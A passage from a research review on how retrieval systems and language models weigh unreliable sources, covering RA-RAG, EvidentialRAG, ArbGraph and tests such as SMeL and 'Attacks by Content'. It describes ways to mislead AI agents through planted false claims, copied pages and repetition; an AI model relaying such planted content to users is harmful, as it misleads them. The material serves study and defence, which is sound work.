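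| No documents | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2 | 45.8 | 29.4 |
| One equal vote per source | 74.0 | 63.4 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Weighted vote, true reliabilities known | 74.5 | 69.9 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a system given the sources' true reliabilities. With one bad source, giving every source an equal vote worked just as well, so estimating reliability matters only when bad sources are common.

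The program could pick out two good sources among seven bad ones without outside help because the good sources agree with each other and the bad ones mostly don't. This is a result of how Hwang and colleagues made the false documents. They prepared nine wrong answers for each question and gave each bad source one of them at random. The right answer therefore gets an average of 1.5 votes per question, while each wrong answer gets about 0.4.

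If all seven bad sources had given the same wrong answer, that answer would have averaged about 3.8 votes, against 1.5 for the correct one. RA-RAG would probably have rated the seven as reliable and the two good sources as unreliable. A network of sites that republish the same material resembles this case much more than it resembles the test, and RA-RAG has no step for detecting copies.

The system can handle large numbers of sources because it is nearly as accurate when it queries only a few of them. With 1,000 sources, asking every one took 1,000 language model calls per question and gave 78.0% accuracy, while stopping after four relevant answers took about nine calls and gave 76.8%. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant. The reduction in calls applies only when the system answers users, because it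 must still put the test questions to every source beforehand.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on three real sources: two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google News, and had GPT-4o-mini answer from the top 20 results. They compared the estimates with PolitiFact's verdicts for the politicians and with their own checks for the account. The last column shows the score from giving all of a source's claims whichever verdict was more common for that source.

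| | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Claims judged correctly | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates ranked the three sources correctly and were never more than 8 points out. The scores for the politicians may overstate the method's accuracy, because a news search can return reports of PolitiFact's own verdict, as it did in the tests by DeVerna and colleagues. The account on X better shows how the method works on fresh news, and there it did only slightly better than accepting every post. For the politicians, "actual reliability" covers only the claims that PolitiFact chose to check, which tend to be doubtful, so their reliability across everything they say could be much higher.

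### What to do when the sources still disagree

Even good estimates of reliability can leave two answers close together, and a vote hides how close they were. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, keep a separate number for uncertainty and use it to decide what kind of answer to give. A small language model reads each retrieved passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score, *e*. With *M* candidate answers, the scores become shares that add up to 1:

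- belief in an answer = *e*/(total evidence + *M*)
- uncertainty = *M*/(total evidence + *M*)

Suppose one passage names Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, another names Einstein, and each gets an evidence score of 8 for its own answer. Each passage then has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. To combine them, the system first multiplies the two beliefs to measure the conflict, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It moves 60% of the conflict into uncertainty and adds the uncertainty that the passages share, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The combined uncertainty is about 0.42, which leaves a belief of about 0.29 in each name.

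The system answers directly if uncertainty is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if it is from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if it is 0.65 or higher. Here it would report the disagreement. A traditional formula for combining evidence discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which would put the uncertainty at only 0.11. If both passages had named Röntgen, the uncertainty would have been 0.04 and the system would have answered "Röntgen".

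Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions where the retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. They compared it with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of search results and tries to repair poor ones.

| | Ordinary retrieval | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts that the answer acknowledged and explained | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
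| Answers that declined to commit | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |

EvidentialRAG makes fewer unsupported claims partly because it declines to answer more often. But its score on a measure of factual accuracy also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1, so declining more often doesn't explain all of the improvement. On ordinary questions, it did about as well as Corrective RAG, with 53.8% exact matches compared with 54.1%.

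The system treats all passages as equally reliable, which Hossain and colleagues list as a limitation, and it doesn't check for copies. In the Nobel example, if a copy of the Einstein passage arrives third, the formula lowers the uncertainty to 0.22 and the system answers "Einstein" without mentioning any disagreement. If the same three passages arrive with the Röntgen one last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports the conflict. One copied page can therefore make the system give a wrong answer confidently instead of reporting the disagreement, depending on the order of the search results.

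*ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to settle conflicts before the model writes a long answer. It breaks the documents into single claims, drops those unrelated to the question, and merges those that mean the same thing, so that ten paraphrases of one statement don't look like ten confirmations. It then links the remaining claims that support or contradict one another, much as MIRAGE does.

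Each claim has a credibility between 0 and 1, which the system stores as log-odds, the same quantity as the weight of a source in truth discovery. In each round, the system selects up to three contradictions, preferring those in which both claims are credible and their credibilities are nearly equal. A language model reads the two claims and whatever supports them, then chooses a winner unless it finds too little evidence to decide. The winner's log-odds rise by 0.8 and the loser's fall by 0.8. At the end, the system keeps every claim with a credibility of at least 0.3. A claim that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.31 after one defeat and 0.17 after two, so a single bad decision doesn't eliminate it.

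With ArbGraph, the small model Qwen3-4B covered 83.3% of the facts in the reference answers on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The best competing method covered 79.2%, and ordinary retrieval covered 63.5%. ArbGraph's coverage fell to 66.1% when it treated the claims as a list without links, and to 72.2% when it settled all conflicts in a single round. On a second set of questions, 33.3% of the claims in ArbGraph's answers were unsupported or wrong, compared with 36.9% for the best competing method on that measure and 51.4% for ordinary retrieval.

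All the documents in these tests came from Wikipedia, so the results show little about how ArbGraph would handle unreliable publishers. One of Niu and colleagues' examples is about whether the United States belongs to the East Asia Summit. One page said the country joined in 2011, and another said its president skipped the 2017 meeting. Both statements are true, and the system correctly treated the absence as compatible with membership. Reconciling true statements is useful, but it is a different skill from recognising a false report.

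Merging also only partly solves the copying problem. It stops repetition from counting as support, but a copied article usually contains several related claims, which can support one another in the graph. Also, once ten independent reports of a fact are merged into one claim, the method's updates don't use the number of reports behind it. Dong and colleagues' discount is more precise because it distinguishes ten independent reports from ten copies.

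### What the estimates need

To estimate a source's reliability, a program needs enough claims that other sources also address. If a source is right on 8 of 10 such claims, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Its weight on a yes-or-no question could then range from roughly 0 to 2.8, so the program might ignore the source or let it outvote six mediocre ones. Each source in RA-RAG's tests gave about 120 answers. If a source got 96 of 120 right, the range would narrow to between 72% and 86%.

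Many sites never reach such numbers. The average bookshop in Dong and colleagues' data listed only 28 of the 1,263 books. A local newspaper may be the only outlet that reports on its town council, so comparing it with other sources can't establish whether those reports are accurate. Hwang and colleagues mention the same difficulty with specialised subjects.

Truth discovery methods also need errors to be independent, or copied in a way that a program can detect. Detecting copies doesn't help when many sources share a misconception. Because the loop begins with a majority vote, it would accept the misconception and rate the few correct sources as less reliable. Like every other method, truth discovery needs a trusted starting point, which by default is the majority view. An operator can provide a better one by holding fixed some answers that people have checked by hand.

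Finally, a source's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy only if the source stays much the same. A newspaper can change owners, and an attacker can take over a respected account. Hwang and colleagues note that RA-RAG would keep trusting that account until the next update. Reliability can also vary by subject, so a site that is right about football results 99% of the time may not deserve the same trust on vaccines.

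Dong and colleagues' simulations show how a source's accuracy on other claims can lead a system to accept a false one. Even 1,000 sites that copied everything from one another couldn't get one false answer accepted against 25 ordinary sources. A few sites that were accurate about everything else could, because the weight they had earned from true claims also applied to the false one. Getting several false answers accepted was much harder for these sites, because each additional shared error made their copying easier to detect.

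## Do language models use information about their sources well?

RA-RAG estimates the reliability of its sources and uses a formula to weight their votes. A simpler approach is to put the documents in the model's input, name or describe each one's source, and let the model weigh them. Schlichtkrull's proposal depends on models doing this well. Models could fail because they can't identify which sources are reliable, or because they can but don't use that information when they answer.

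### Relevance before credibility

In an early test, Wan, Wallace and Klein (*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, 2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find paragraphs arguing each side. They gave a model one paragraph from each side, told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph argued for.

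A paragraph's similarity to the question predicted its win rate well for all five models except GPT-4. When the researchers added a line at the top of a paragraph stating that the text was about the question, its win rate rose substantially. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the tone more neutral, made little difference or lowered the win rate.

It makes sense for a model to look for relevant text, but a statement that the text is relevant adds no evidence, and anyone can put one on a web page. Ignoring the references is easier to defend, because another language model had added them and they were no sign that the paragraph was right. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and dates, so their test shows which features of a text sway a model, but not how a model treats a named publisher.

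### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, did name the sources. GPT-4o wrote documents for them about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, which no model could know about from training. Each document imitated the style of one source and carried its web address. The reliable sources were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The others were the forum Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling text with no known author. The prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources in three tasks:

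- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, so the model should reply "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one. For example, an encyclopaedia article puts an agency's budget at $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers it as $9.5 billion.
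- **Writing a summary.** The model receives one reliable and one unreliable document, and should leave out what only the unreliable one contains.

The table shows error rates as percentages. For contradictions and summaries, each figure is an average over the three reliable sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Unreliable source | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
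|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignoring a dubious source** | | | | |
| 4chan | 99.5 | 37.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| Fan fiction | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| No known author | 99.3 | 46.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| **Resolving a contradiction** | | | | |
| Reddit | 29.3 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 4chan | 11.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Fan fiction | 26.3 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| No known author | 14.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| **Writing a summary** | | | | |
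| Reddit | 70.6 | 62.6 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| 4chan | 26.1 | 7.4 | 27.7 | 48.4 |
| Fan fiction | 39.0 | 13.8 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
| No known author | 27.6 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 42.7 |

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this only for contradictions. In summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o with every kind of unreliable source, and when the answer appeared only in a dubious document, o3 and o4-mini repeated it almost every time.

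Error rates also depended on which sources were paired. GPT-4o was wrong 27.7% of the time when Reddit contradicted *Britannica* and 33.8% of the time when Reddit contradicted the *New York Times*. The strangest result is that o3 was wrong 27.7% of the time when Wikipedia contradicted a text with no known author, but less than 5% of the time when *Britannica* or the *New York Times* contradicted one.

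Most of the models usually chose the better source when they had a choice, so they could evidently tell the sources apart. But they used the bad source when no better one was available. Chatbots failed in the same way when the Pravda network was the only source on a subject.

Models sometimes judge a source correctly in their written reasoning but use it anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a fan fiction document was creative writing and needed caution, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman observed that the model often seemed to lose track of its own warnings as its reasoning went on.

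Another test used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a contradictory detail inserted, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on 150 pairs, failed 24.0% of the time, but very few of its failures were false answers, because it replied "I don't know" in 22% of cases. When asked to explain one such reply, it described Reuters as the more trustworthy source. Replying "I don't know" makes poor use of that information about the source, though it does less harm than repeating the false version.

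Newer models have a similar weakness with statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, four sources in a workplace message thread estimate how many customers a company keeps, and one of them disagrees with the rest. In some versions, the dissenter reports an impossible 95% confidence interval, only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. The usual formula for the width is:

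width = 2 × 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a share *p* of 75% and a sample size *n* of 2,400, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide, so the reported one is nearly 60 times too narrow. When Opus 4.5 reviewed this claim by itself, it found the flaw every time.

To measure how far the dissenter pulled a model's estimate within the thread, Pradhan and Goley calculated an index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the others)/(dissenter's figure − average of the others)

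An index of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. Across three scenarios, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 when the dissenter's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.58 and 0.48, respectively. In one case, the dissenter's figure was 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the dissenter significant weight, and estimated 52% to 55%.

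The models detected errors unevenly even when they saw a claim by itself. They criticised every claim they reviewed, including the valid ones, and no model identified an impossible *p*-value in a marketing scenario more than 23% of the time.

A checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for reduced Opus 4.5's index from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems too strong a description for GPT-5.4, whose index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. The checklist didn't help three of the six models, and an operator seldom knows in advance which errors to list.

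### Which sources models prefer

A model's treatment of a source can depend on what it learned about that publisher in training. To test the effect of the kind of source separately, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the sources and the facts. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The two tables in each pair gave different but equally plausible values for one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and asked 13 open models which value was right.

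The researchers measured a model's preference for a source as the change in an answer's probability when the sources were named. If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when an agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources accounts for how likely the model was to choose that answer anyway. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because position in the list often affects a model's choice.

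All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

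This ranking is a reasonable starting point, but Schuster and colleagues don't recommend it for every question. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always preferred newspapers to individuals would get that case wrong.

Repetition was enough to overturn the models' ranking of sources. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and measured how much the models' preference changed.

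| How the input presented the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

The models responded strongly to a second copy of a claim from the same user, even though the copy added no evidence, and only weakly to the name of a second user. A retriever that returns the same claim from several pages could therefore make a model favour a poor source, even if every page is correctly labelled.

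Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. Repetition then shifted the model's preference between agencies and social media users by 7.2 points, down from 33.2. A system could also delete exact copies before the model reads them, though paraphrases are harder to catch. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so these results may not hold for reasoning models.

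In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models, up to GPT-5, respond to figures attributed to real news sites. They used 132 sites, with reliability ratings that Lin and colleagues had combined from several raters. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After the model answered, they told it what figure one of the sites gave, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. They ran nearly 670,000 trials.

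A model that used the ratings sensibly would change its answer more for a more reliable site. In matched comparisons, the more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, so the models made little use of either. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

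The researchers paired sites with figures independently of whether the figures were true. Ignoring a site's reliability therefore didn't make the models less accurate in this test, but it would on the web, where reliable sites are right more often.

These results seem to conflict with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. Models may be much better at telling a government agency from an unknown user than a careful newspaper from a careless one. The tests also differed, as one compared two sources side by side and the other presented a single site's claim against the model's own answer.

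Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked models to rate each site before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the combined ratings from Lin and colleagues, so they were only partly accurate. The models also applied their own ratings inconsistently, as their changes of answer correlated at 0.46 with those ratings. So better information about publishers would fix only part of the problem. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between the changes and actual reliability, but only to 0.09.

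### Giving the model a background check

Schlichtkrull tried to supply the missing knowledge with background texts on publishers, called media background checks. The dataset contains 6,709 of them, taken from MBFC's reports. Since MBFC covers only some publishers, Schlichtkrull also tested whether a language model could write new ones. The version with search works in four steps:

1. It runs seven standard searches on the publisher, each about a different part of its background.
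2. It takes up to 30 results from Google for each search, excluding MBFC and sites that link to it.
3. A small question-answering model extracts answers from the results.
4. A language model adds the answers to the background check a few facts at a time.

The main measure, fact recall, is the share of facts in MBFC's report that the generated check also contains. Schlichtkrull counted contradictions separately as errors.

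| | Fact recall | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 from memory | 22.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with search | 26.1% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B from memory | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with search | 25.1% | 10.7% |

The scoring was imperfect, since MBFC's own reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves, but the generated checks still left out most of what the reports contained. In ten checks Schlichtkrull examined by hand, the most common omission was a name, such as the editor's. The checks also left out three failed fact-checks, which matter more to a reader deciding whether to believe the publisher. Both models are old, and a current one with better search would probably find more.

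Eleven researchers in language technology then judged whether the checks were useful. In one experiment, each answered ten questions on controversial subjects or known misinformation, using two web pages that disagreed. Some questions came with background checks written by GPT-3.5 with search. The researchers rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult).

| | With checks | Without checks |
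|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of deciding which source to trust | 1.95 | 2.88 |
| Difficulty of answering | 2.24 | 2.81 |
| Said they had enough information | 78.2% | 70.9% |

Only the difference in deciding whom to trust was statistically significant. Some participants without a check had looked up the publisher themselves, so the checks partly saved the other participants that work.

Schlichtkrull didn't report whether the participants' answers were right, so we don't know whether their easier decisions were also better. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy in a test with four researchers and 20 claims. The researchers were right 49.5% of the time without background information, 50.3% with MBFC's reports, and 48.5% when generated texts filled the gaps in MBFC's coverage. They often answered "unsure". The test showed no sign of a benefit, but it was too small to rule one out.

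Schlichtkrull's other experiment tested whether the checks improve a model's answers. GPT-4 answered each of ten questions from one web page, then from another that disagreed with it. It answered from each page twice, once with a background check and once without. The 11 researchers compared the resulting 20 pairs of answers, making 220 judgements in total.

| | With check | Without check | Equally good |
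|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 165 | 26 | 29 |
| Gives a better understanding | 69 | 56 | 95 |

They also rated how misled they would feel by each answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Answers with a check averaged 1.57 and those without averaged 2.58.

The preference is too large to be due to chance. The result for understanding is much weaker. Schlichtkrull reports it as significant, but excluding ties, a split at least as uneven as 69 to 56 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The judges apparently valued the cautions about the source more than any new information about the subject.

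Experts on misinformation may like such cautions more than other users do, and again nobody scored the answers for accuracy. GPT-4 also received only one page at a time, so the experiment shows that a model can qualify its answer when it has information about the publisher, but not whether it can choose correctly between two publishers. The information about the publisher also needs checking, which leads to the regress that Schlichtkrull concedes.

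### Warning the model about a bad document

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested a more direct use of source information. An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as research or shopping. Someone can mislead it by publishing a false claim that it will find, without hiding instructions in a web page. In one example, the claim advertises an investment scheme with returns of 8% to 12% a month, enough to more than double the investor's money in a year.

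Claude Opus 4 drafted 60 scenarios, which Schlichtkrull edited, with ten each about finance, health, law, politics, charities and useless products. In each, the model had found a misleading document during a task and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it should pass the information on to the user. Some versions added a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models. The table shows the percentage of misleading documents that each of six models passed on.

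| | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Command R+ | 98.3 | 76.7 | 38.3 | 31.7 |

Across the 19 models, the rate ranged from 61.7% to 98.3% without help and from 0% to 31.7% with both the source warning and the refutation. The source warning worked better than the refutation for every model. The models found fake charities hardest to recognise and passed on 99.5% of them without help.

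All 60 documents were bad, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B may have used the warnings intelligently, or it may have rejected any document that came with a negative comment. Distinguishing these would require testing it on true documents, some with mistaken warnings. The models also could not answer that they would pass the document on with a caution, as a careful assistant might.

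Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings, and they were always correct. A filter that acted on the same warnings would have blocked all 60 documents, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a warning to deletion. In practice, the warnings would come from a detector or a generated background check, and some would be wrong.

General advice to be sceptical helped less. The official instructions for the chatbot Grok 3 include "do not blindly trust sources". With those instructions, Grok 3 relayed 65.0% of the bad documents, compared with 91.7% under the plain prompt. When Schlichtkrull removed the lines about scepticism, the figure rose only to 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the instructions.

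### Describing sources or deleting them

Ge and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between deleting documents from poor sources and telling the model about those sources. They collected fact-checked claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages, and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. People confirmed that the pages conflicted for 287 questions. The correct answer to 236 of these was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would be right 82.2% of the time, more often than most of the systems tested. Macro F1 is a fairer measure because that program would score only about 45 on it.

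The researchers used two sets of background information. One contained only MBFC's reports, so some publishers had no background text. The other filled those gaps with texts generated by a method based on Schlichtkrull's. The researchers then either deleted pages from publishers labelled as having low credibility, or kept every page eligible and put the background text next to each paragraph the model received. The table shows macro F1 for the 287 questions.

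| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about sources | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| **MBFC's reports only** | | | |
| Poor sources deleted | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Sources described | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| **MBFC's reports and generated texts** | | | |
| Poor sources deleted | 58.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| Sources described | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 |

Describing sources to the model worked better than deleting them, for every model and both sets of information. Deletion made almost no difference when the system relied on MBFC alone, perhaps because MBFC's gaps left few pages to delete. When generated texts covered more publishers, deletion lowered every model's score, but letting the model read the same texts did not.

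The labels probably explain much of this. To delete a page, the system had to reduce a whole description to "high", "medium" or "low". Its labelling method was right only about 70% of the time on a standard set of publishers. Deletion can also remove the only page with the evidence needed to reject a claim. Using credibility scores in the ranking was no better than deletion, and it lowered all three models' performance when the credibility scores came from MBFC alone.

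Describing sources helped modestly, by 0.3 to 4.3 points over no information. With 287 questions, the smallest differences could be due to chance. Ge and colleagues mention gains of 10 points in F1 for Llama and 5 points in accuracy for Mistral on a larger set of 611 questions, but their listed results show gains of only about 3 and 2.5 points over direct answers without source information. All three models are small and old by current standards.

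Wrong descriptions of sources misled models in individual cases. One question asked whether Britain's deficit had come down under the Conservatives. The fact-checking charity Full Fact supported the correct answer, "yes", and the website Tax Research UK supported "no". A generated text described Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model answered "no". In other cases, three poor sources contradicted one good one and the model followed the majority, much as repetition swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

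Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave each publisher a single level of credibility, although reliability can vary by topic and over time. A written description can capture this variation better than a label. Schlichtkrull found that some of MBFC's reports warn about a publisher's coverage of one subject, such as health care. A model that reads the warning can discount the publisher's articles on vaccines and still use its reports of election results, while a filter that has only the label "low" deletes both.
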